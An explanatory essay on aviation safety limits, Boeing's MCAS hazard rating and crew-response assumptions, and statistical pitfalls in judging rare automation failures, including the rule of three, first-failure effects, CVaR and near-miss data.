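The limit of one in a billion comes from a target for the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target was fewer than one accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, they divided the allowable risk equally among these conditions.

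### Where the crew comes in

The FAA lets a manufacturer put a failure in a less severe class if pilots can recognise it and act on it. The manufacturer must first verify that the aircraft gives the necessary indications, that pilots will recognise them, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. If all three are verified, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that the action succeeds; otherwise it has to change the task or the system.

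The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so in effect it treats the probability that a crew fails to recover as either 0 or too high to accept.

This matters because the limits are so far apart. Suppose a failure leads to a crash unless the pilots correct it, and the manufacturer rates it as major because it expects them to do so. The failure is then allowed to happen once in 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, crashes stay within the catastrophic limit only if pilots fail to recover no more than once in 10,000 times. If they fail once in 100 times, which would still be a very good record for an unexpected emergency, the crash rate is 100 times the limit.

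The 2024 guidance provides some protection against this. Under it, manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and should not use crew action as a substitute for good system design. The revision also carries out a 2020 instruction from Congress, given after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times.

### How Boeing rated an MCAS failure

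The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigations of both crashes, examined how Boeing had assessed the system involved and published its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model it came from. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed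 high, MCAS started again 5 seconds later.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake in normal flight and moved the stabiliser as far as the system could, and rated the hazard as major. It reasoned that pilots would easily recognise the problem because a wheel beside them would turn, the control column would feel heavier and the flight path would change. It also assumed that they could hold the aircraft level with the column or the trim switches. If the stabiliser kept moving, it expected them to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim.

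Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. The FAA told manufacturers in its flight-test guide to assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve any unusual force on the controls.

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a flight simulator, which moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. But Boeing did not simulate anything that might have caused MCAS to activate. One such cause, a false high angle-of-attack reading, also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The pilots in the simulator had one clear problem to solve, without these other warnings.

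The rating also affected the design. If Boeing had rated the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have let one faulty sensor activate MCAS. The assumption about pilots therefore influenced both how often the failure could happen and how well the aircraft was protected against it.

### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off in Indonesia with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and finished the flight by trimming the aircraft by hand.

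The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The pilots countered these movements with the trim switches until the last few, which they did not fully counter. All 189 people on board died.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading. It instructed pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same kind of failure shortly after takeoff, with the left sensor reading 59 degrees higher than the right. The data suggest that they switched off the electric trim, but the nose was still trimmed down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again. MCAS moved the stabiliser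 once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The NTSB notes that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely did not start the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first movement.

Three flights are too few to estimate the probability that recovery fails, but two crashes among them are hard to reconcile with a probability as low as 1 in 10,000. At that probability, if the flights were independent, the chance of two or more crashes would be about 1 in 33 million. This calculation doesn't measure how often sensors fail, because it uses only flights on which a sensor had already failed.

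The crews' difficulty also differed from the one N-SEEV represents, which is missing a faint signal. They had several strong signals at once and had to work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB compares this with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed sensors.

### What Boeing knew about response times

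In its final report on the aircraft, the House Transportation Committee (2020) revealed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within 4 seconds. The pilot described the condition as catastrophic. CBS News reports that the test data date from 2012 and that six internal documents recorded the result over several years, but that Boeing never told the FAA or its customers.

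On the Lion Air accident flight, the first MCAS movement lasted 10 seconds. If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate, a pilot who reacts after 4 seconds stops it less than halfway through, while one who takes 10 seconds lets it finish. One test pilot's slow response was a reason to test more pilots before relying on a quick one, especially since a test pilot would be expected to do better than most, though a single response doesn't establish how long pilots take on average.

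According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing eventually decided that pilots could react within 4 seconds, which was one reason for the major rating. The committee also found that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments after making MCAS more powerful and letting it operate in more conditions. The NTSB gives a slightly different account, in which pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after a change in March 2016 and the rating stayed the same. Both accounts could be true if Boeing repeated the pilots' evaluation but not the rest of the analysis.

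An international panel of regulators had already reached similar conclusions about the certification process. It found that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents, Reuters reports. The panel also warned that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer to recognise and respond to a malfunction than the test guidance suggests, as quoted in AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

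### What has changed since

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, and other manufacturers to reassess their airliners, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure. It asked the FAA to notify regulators in other countries, develop better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and build those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound together, and then to require those systems.

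Boeing added further layers of protection to the MCAS software. For the newer 737 MAX 7, the FAA also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts, in response to the 2020 law and NTSB recommendations, before approving the aircraft in August 2026 (FAA, 2026). It approved the larger MAX 10 on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, including those on safety assessments and human factors.

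The MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which should make false readings less common. It also lets pilots silence stall and overspeed warnings, which removes some of the distraction when a false reading occurs. The changes therefore address both the failure rate and the chance of recovery. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the company's deputy chief pilot for the 737 says the new system will also replace an extensive checklist with a much simpler one.

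From October 2027, the law described in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) bars the FAA from certifying a newly built MAX without these features or their equivalents. From October 2029, the law prohibits operating any MAX without them, including older aircraft.

Methods for predicting the crew's response have changed less. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group, reviewed the official reports on the MAX and made 15 recommendations on subjects such as pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests (GAMA, 2023). GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) then described a method in which analysts identify a possible crew error and rate its severity twice, with and without the features meant to prevent or limit it. The method is qualitative, so it still gives no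 recovery failure probability.

### A limit or a trade-off

Neither standard includes the benefit of the automation. A system that saves an airline a lot of money has to meet the same limit as one that saves it nothing. An expected-value calculation can therefore favor a system that fails the limit or reject one that meets it.

Suppose a new automatic system would prevent one crash in every 10 million flight hours but cause five in every billion through its own failures. It would prevent 20 crashes for each one it caused, so its expected value is strongly positive. But its failure rate is five times the catastrophic limit, and FAA guidance ordinarily allows at most about three times the limit. If the fleet flies 10 million hours a year, each year of delay to make the system more reliable means about one crash that the system would have prevented.

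Conversely, a system that offers very little benefit can meet the limit and still cost more than it saves. Suppose it saves 10 cents per flight hour and causes a crash once in 2 billion hours, which is within the limit. If a crash costs 1 billion dollars, the expected loss is 50 cents per hour, five times the saving.

Expected value has the advantage of detecting both mistakes. It also distinguishes between accidents that a standard puts in the same class, such as one that kills two people and one that kills 200, and it lets a designer choose among designs that all meet the limits.

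Limits also mean that nobody has to put a price on a life or agree on what an hour of a pilot's effort is worth. Passengers bear the risk while the company gets most of the savings, and a limit stops the company from trading passengers' safety for those savings. If manufacturers could offset danger with routine benefits, they would also have a reason to exaggerate those benefits, which regulators would find hard to check. For a system that could kill hundreds of people, the limits should therefore come first, like the minimum standard of recovery in Gan and Gan's model.

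Neither method can make up for a wrong assumption about recovery. The FAA has good reason to doubt that anyone can calculate the probability of crew error accurately, because the existing models have passed so few tests. But an analysis that assumes the pilots will respond successfully sets that probability to zero. A safer practice would be to rate the failure a second time as if nobody responded, and to rely on the less severe rating only if tests with realistic alerts and unprepared crews support it. For MCAS, the second rating would have been catastrophic, and Boeing would have had to protect the aircraft against a single faulty sensor no matter how quickly it expected pilots to react.

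## How can good average results hide rare, costly failures?

When a designer compares two degrees of automation by trying both and averaging the results, the averages may mislead her even if she records everything correctly. The trial may end before anything fails, or it may mix people's first failures with later ones, which they usually handle better. Even if the average is accurate, the system's worst outcome may be unacceptable.

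### Trials that end before anything fails

Suppose that a higher degree of automation gains 3 dollars per task over hand control and a lower degree gains 2 dollars. Both fail once in 100,000 tasks. A failure costs 200,000 dollars on average with the higher degree and 50,000 with the lower one, because operators recover more often with less automation. The expected losses are 2.00 and 0.50 dollars per task, so the lower degree is better, with a net gain of about 1.50 dollars per task compared with about 1.00 for the higher degree.

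Now suppose the designer tries each design for 1,000 tasks. The chance that the higher degree never fails in its trial is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 = 99%.

If it doesn't fail during the trial, it averages exactly 3 dollars per task and ranks first. If it fails once, its average drops to about −197 dollars. No trial of this length can produce an average near the true value of 1 dollar.

A longer trial helps surprisingly slowly. The table assumes that failures are independent and that every failure of a given design costs the same.

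| Tasks with each design | Chance that the higher degree never fails | Chance that the trial ranks it first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 40% |
| 300,000 | 5% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 0 | 22% |

With 300,000 tasks, the designer will almost certainly see a failure, but she still has a one-in-three chance of picking the wrong design. The expected number of failures is three, but she could see one or five by chance.

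Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them of a simple formula, now known as the rule of three, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were at this limit, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n cases. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

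After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the designer can therefore conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, or 1 in 333. The true rate in the example is 300 times lower. The higher degree of automation gains 1 dollar per task but adds 150,000 dollars to the cost of each failure, so it pays only if failures are rarer than about 1 in 150,000 tasks. By the rule of three, she would need 450,000 tasks without a failure to be confident of that. The tasks would also have to resemble those in real use, because results from good weather can't establish how often the system fails in fog.

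*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as the failure rate in the net-value formula can lead to a bad decision. With a failure rate of 0.3%, the higher degree of automation would lose 597 dollars per task and the lower one 148, so the designer would reject both, although both are better than hand control. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the failure rate and updating it with the new data.

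For example, suppose earlier versions of the automation failed twice in 200,000 tasks, and the designer has good reason to think the new version is similar. A simple update is to add the 1,000 new tasks to the old ones, which gives two failures in 201,000 tasks, or 1 in 100,500. She would then correctly choose the lower degree of automation. The new tasks barely change this estimate, so it is only as good as her reasons for thinking the versions are similar.

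### Why the first failure is different

A designer can observe more failures in a short experiment by making the automation fail several times for each participant. But after the first failure, participants know that the automation can fail.

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 studies in which pilots met unexpected events. Wickens and colleagues also used most of these studies to test N-SEEV. Pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones. The overall miss rate was 32%, which implies that only about one event in six was a pilot's first, so the average mostly describes pilots who had already met an unexpected event.

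Suppose an experiment exposes each person to ten automation failures, and people miss the first 48% of the time and each later one 29% of the time. The average miss rate is 31%. If operators in real use rarely meet more than one failure, their miss rate will be close to 48%, and a designer who relies on the average will underestimate the expected loss by about a third.

When failures are rare, most of them happen to operators who have never had one before. If the automation fails once in 100,000 tasks and an operator does 2,000 tasks a year for 20 years, she has a 67% chance of never seeing a failure. Across many such operators, 82% of failures would be the operator's first.

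The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. The whole difference came from events outside the aircraft, and the tunnel display may explain part of it. Many of the pilots also flew alone, and a second pilot would presumably catch some of the events they missed. On the other hand, the pilots only had to notice something clearly visible. Hooey and colleagues left out events that required pilots to diagnose a problem from several signs, so the rates don't include failures of understanding.

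Driving studies allow a cleaner comparison because they measure the same people twice. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants, Zhang and co-authors (2019) found that drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from an automated car. Drivers who took over twice were 1.00 second faster the second time, a difference of 28 metres at 100 kilometres an hour.

Most of these drivers received a signal telling them to take over, so the difference might not be the same when the automation fails without warning. Averages may also understate the danger, because across the studies, conditions with slower average times had a much wider spread of times (the correlation was .82). If first takeovers follow this pattern, the slowest drivers will be delayed by more than a second.

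Warning people in advance does not necessarily remove the surprise. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The system's reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly what the system could not do. Still, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, seemingly because they expected the car to deal with it.

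### Averages weighted by time

In the mid-1990s, Wickens wrote an early paper on the trade-off between designing for routine and for unexpected performance. The paper rejected weighting a system's performance in each situation by how often that situation occurs, because poor performance in unexpected situations has a far higher expected cost. Under that weighting, if 95% of operation is routine, routine performance would count for 95% of the score.

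His main example was the cockpit display. Pilots spend perhaps 95 to 99% of their flying time keeping to a path, and a forward view with a tunnel to follow works best for this. But that view shows little of the surroundings, and a wider view from above better shows pilots where other aircraft and high ground are. The later pilot studies are consistent with his concern. Pilots missed 36% of unexpected outside events with a head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the windscreen, and 27% without one.

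In an invented example, display A scores 90 out of 100 in routine flight and 40 in unexpected situations, while display B scores 80 and 70. If unexpected situations take up 5% of flight time, the time-weighted averages are 87.5 for A and 79.5 for B. But if a point lost in an unexpected situation does 20 times as much harm as a point lost in routine flight, the weighted averages are 64 for A and 75 for B. B has the higher average whenever that ratio is above about 6. The second calculation is still an expected-value calculation, but it corrects the first by weighting the scores by harm as well as time.

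Wickens saw the same conflict in procedures. A checklist works well for a simple fault, but following it blindly can make matters worse when several faults occur at once.

He also objected to averaging over operators. The least skilled are the most likely to fail when something unexpected happens, so he wanted tests to include them and give their results extra weight. Certification flights do nearly the opposite, because they use highly qualified test pilots who expect the failures in the test plan. The 737 MAX crashes later showed how much this difference can matter.

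One remedy Wickens considered was a compromise display that is adequate for both purposes. Another was to show two displays at once, which takes up space and gives the pilot more to look at. A third was to switch between them, but the pilot might forget which one is on. The most radical was to let an autopilot handle routine guidance and design the display mainly for the unexpected. He added that, under this option, pilots should keep making some of the navigation decisions and designers should always assume that the automation can fail.

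### An accurate average with an unacceptable extreme

Even a designer who knows every probability and cost exactly may not want to choose by expected value alone, the criterion that Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed. She could instead choose the design whose worst outcome is least bad, or compare designs by conditional value at risk, which is the average of only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

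We can compare the three criteria using the gains and costs from the first example, but with automation that fails once in a million tasks. A small company that does 10,000 tasks a year would then have a failure in about 1% of years. The results in dollars per year are as follows.

| | Hand control | Lower degree | Higher degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year without a failure | 0 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
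| Year with a failure | 0 | −30,000 | −170,000 |
| Expected value | 0 | 19,500 | **28,000** |
| Average of the worst 5% of years | 0 | **10,000** | −10,000 |
| Worst case | **0** | −30,000 | −170,000 |

Each criterion leads to a different design. For the lower degree of automation, the worst 5% of years are the 1% with a failure and another 4% without one, so their average is (−30,000 + 4 × 20,000) / 5, or 10,000 dollars.

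The worst-case rule doesn't take probability into account, so a company following it would choose hand control even if the automation failed only once in a billion tasks. The table also makes hand control look safer than it is, because it sets the result of hand control to zero every year. If hand control could also cause an accident that costs 200,000 dollars, it would be no safer than the higher degree of automation under the worst-case rule, however often such accidents happened. The worst case is also hard to define. Two failures in one year would be worse than anything in the table, and the company should expect that about once in 20,000 years.

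Conditional value at risk does take probability into account, but the result depends on what share of the worst outcomes the designer averages, and the mathematics doesn't determine the right share. In this example, hand control is best if she averages less than the worst 2.5% of years, the lower degree of automation is best between 2.5% and 15%, and the higher degree is best above 15%.

The average of the worst 5% of years is also more sensitive than expected value to errors in the failure rate. If failures are twice as common as the designer thinks, the higher degree's expected value falls only from 28,000 to 26,000 dollars, but the average of its worst 5% of years falls from −10,000 to −50,000 dollars. If she estimates this average from a short trial, she has the same problem as before, because even the worst results look fine when no failures occur during the trial.

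The right criterion depends on who bears the loss and whether they can survive it. A company with 100 sites like this one would have about one failure a year and could pay for it out of gains of 3 million dollars, so expected value is a reasonable guide to its finances. A small company that a loss of 170,000 dollars would bankrupt might fail before it earns the average gain, and even large firms can face a loss on the scale of Knight Capital's. Spreading the cost over many sites does not help a person injured at one of them. For that kind of harm, a limit on its probability, like those in aviation, should come first.

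### When one failure counts for too much

People can also give rare failures too much weight. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that can change a company's data as well as read it. Such an agent might correct the accounts and file the tax return, where earlier systems would only have estimated the revenue. The benefits build up gradually over many successful tasks, but a single failure can delete a production database or expose private data.

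Ang and colleagues argue that one conspicuous failure can put people off automation far more than its probability justifies. They cite prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses much more heavily than equal gains. They conclude that people who evaluate automation concentrate on the worst case, and that better average reliability will not persuade them as long as a catastrophe remains plausible. This argument draws on earlier work, and they do not test it themselves.

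Such a reaction can be expensive. Suppose the small company adopts the higher degree of automation, has its one-in-a-million failure in the first year, and goes back to hand control for good. It then gives up an expected 28,000 dollars a year, and after a little over seven years the total exceeds what the failure cost.

How much one failure should change the company's mind depends on what it already knew. If the automation had already failed twice in 2 million tasks elsewhere, a third failure in the next 10,000 tasks would raise the estimated rate to about 1 in 670,000, and the higher degree of automation would still have the highest expected value. If those 10,000 tasks were the only experience anyone had, one failure would be a good reason to stop. A failure can also show that an assumption behind the design was wrong, which matters much more than adding one to the failure count.

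The claim that reliability does not affect adoption seems too strong. People board airliners although a crash is always possible, and research on complacency shows that they rely on automation more the longer it works. Someone could ignore a failure she has never experienced and then overreact when it happens. The overreaction may not last. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers, hypothesizes that they watch automation more closely as soon as it fails and gradually relax once it works again. It also notes that earlier studies disagree about whether early or late failures damage trust more.

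Ang and colleagues propose limiting the damage an agent can do. The software around the agent could have it work on an isolated copy of the data until someone approves the changes, or save earlier versions so that people can undo a mistake. In the first example, with a failure once in 100,000 tasks, capping the cost of a failure at 20,000 dollars would raise the net value of the higher degree of automation from about 1.00 to 2.80 dollars per task, and the net value of the lower degree from 1.50 to 1.80. The higher degree would become the better choice, and its worst case would be ten times smaller. But this works only for actions that people can reverse, such as deleting a table that has a backup, and not for leaking data.

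### What staged failures, near misses and stress tests can add

A designer can learn about rare failures faster by separately measuring the failure rate, the probability that operators fail to recover, and the cost of an accident. Suppose an accident costs $1 million, and operators fail to prevent it 20% of the time with the higher degree of automation and 5% of the time with the lower one, which gives the average costs of $200,000 and $50,000 per failure. The designer could stage one failure for each of 100 operators per design in a simulator. About 20 would fail to recover with the higher degree and 5 with the lower one, which would put the true rates at roughly 13 to 29% and 2 to 11%. Seeing the same 200 failures in ordinary use would take about 20 million tasks.

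Staging failures doesn't show how often the automation fails by itself. Studying responses to a first failure also takes many participants, because each person can provide only one. The air traffic control experiment that Wickens describes had 48 participants, so it could record only 48 such responses. Repeating failures gives a more precise estimate of each person's response, but *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out that participants may become highly practised at the few kinds of failure they repeatedly face. Its experiment therefore varied how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing.

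That practice complicates measurement, but it may be useful in training. Wickens recommends exposing operators to a first failure during training, so that a failure in real use won't be their first. He also says people learn more robustly from experience than from a description, which may help explain why instructions did so little for the drivers on the test track. If training reduced operators' miss rate from 48% to 29%, as in the pilot studies, it would prevent about 40% of the misses. That estimate is probably optimistic, because later events in an experiment follow soon after the first, while an operator may have years to forget her training.

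Near-miss records cover failures that people corrected before any harm occurred, and these are often more common than accidents. In a million tasks with the higher degree of automation, the designer should expect about ten failures, of which operators correct eight and two cause accidents. With near-miss records, she could estimate the failure rate from ten events instead of two. The records also come from real work rather than staged events.

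However, they include only the near misses that someone noticed and reported. If operators report half of all near misses, the designer will count six failures instead of ten, and two out of six will appear to have caused accidents instead of two out of ten. The two errors cancel out in the accident rate, which is still two in a million. But she will think that the automation is more reliable than it is and that the operators are worse at recovering, so she may spend money on retraining them when fixing the software would do more good.

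In a stress test, the designer runs the automation in difficult conditions, such as heavy traffic with a faulty sensor. This can show how the automation fails and how bad the results could be. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the designer also has to know how often such conditions occur. Suppose the automation fails in 50 of 1,000 difficult cases. If one ordinary task in 5,000 is that difficult, these cases cause one failure in 100,000 tasks, and both degrees of automation are worth having. If one in 500 is that difficult, they cause one failure in 10,000 tasks, and both degrees lose money.

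The test covers only the difficulties she thought of. The automation might also fail in cases that look easy. She would still need about 300,000 easy tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 100,000 tasks.
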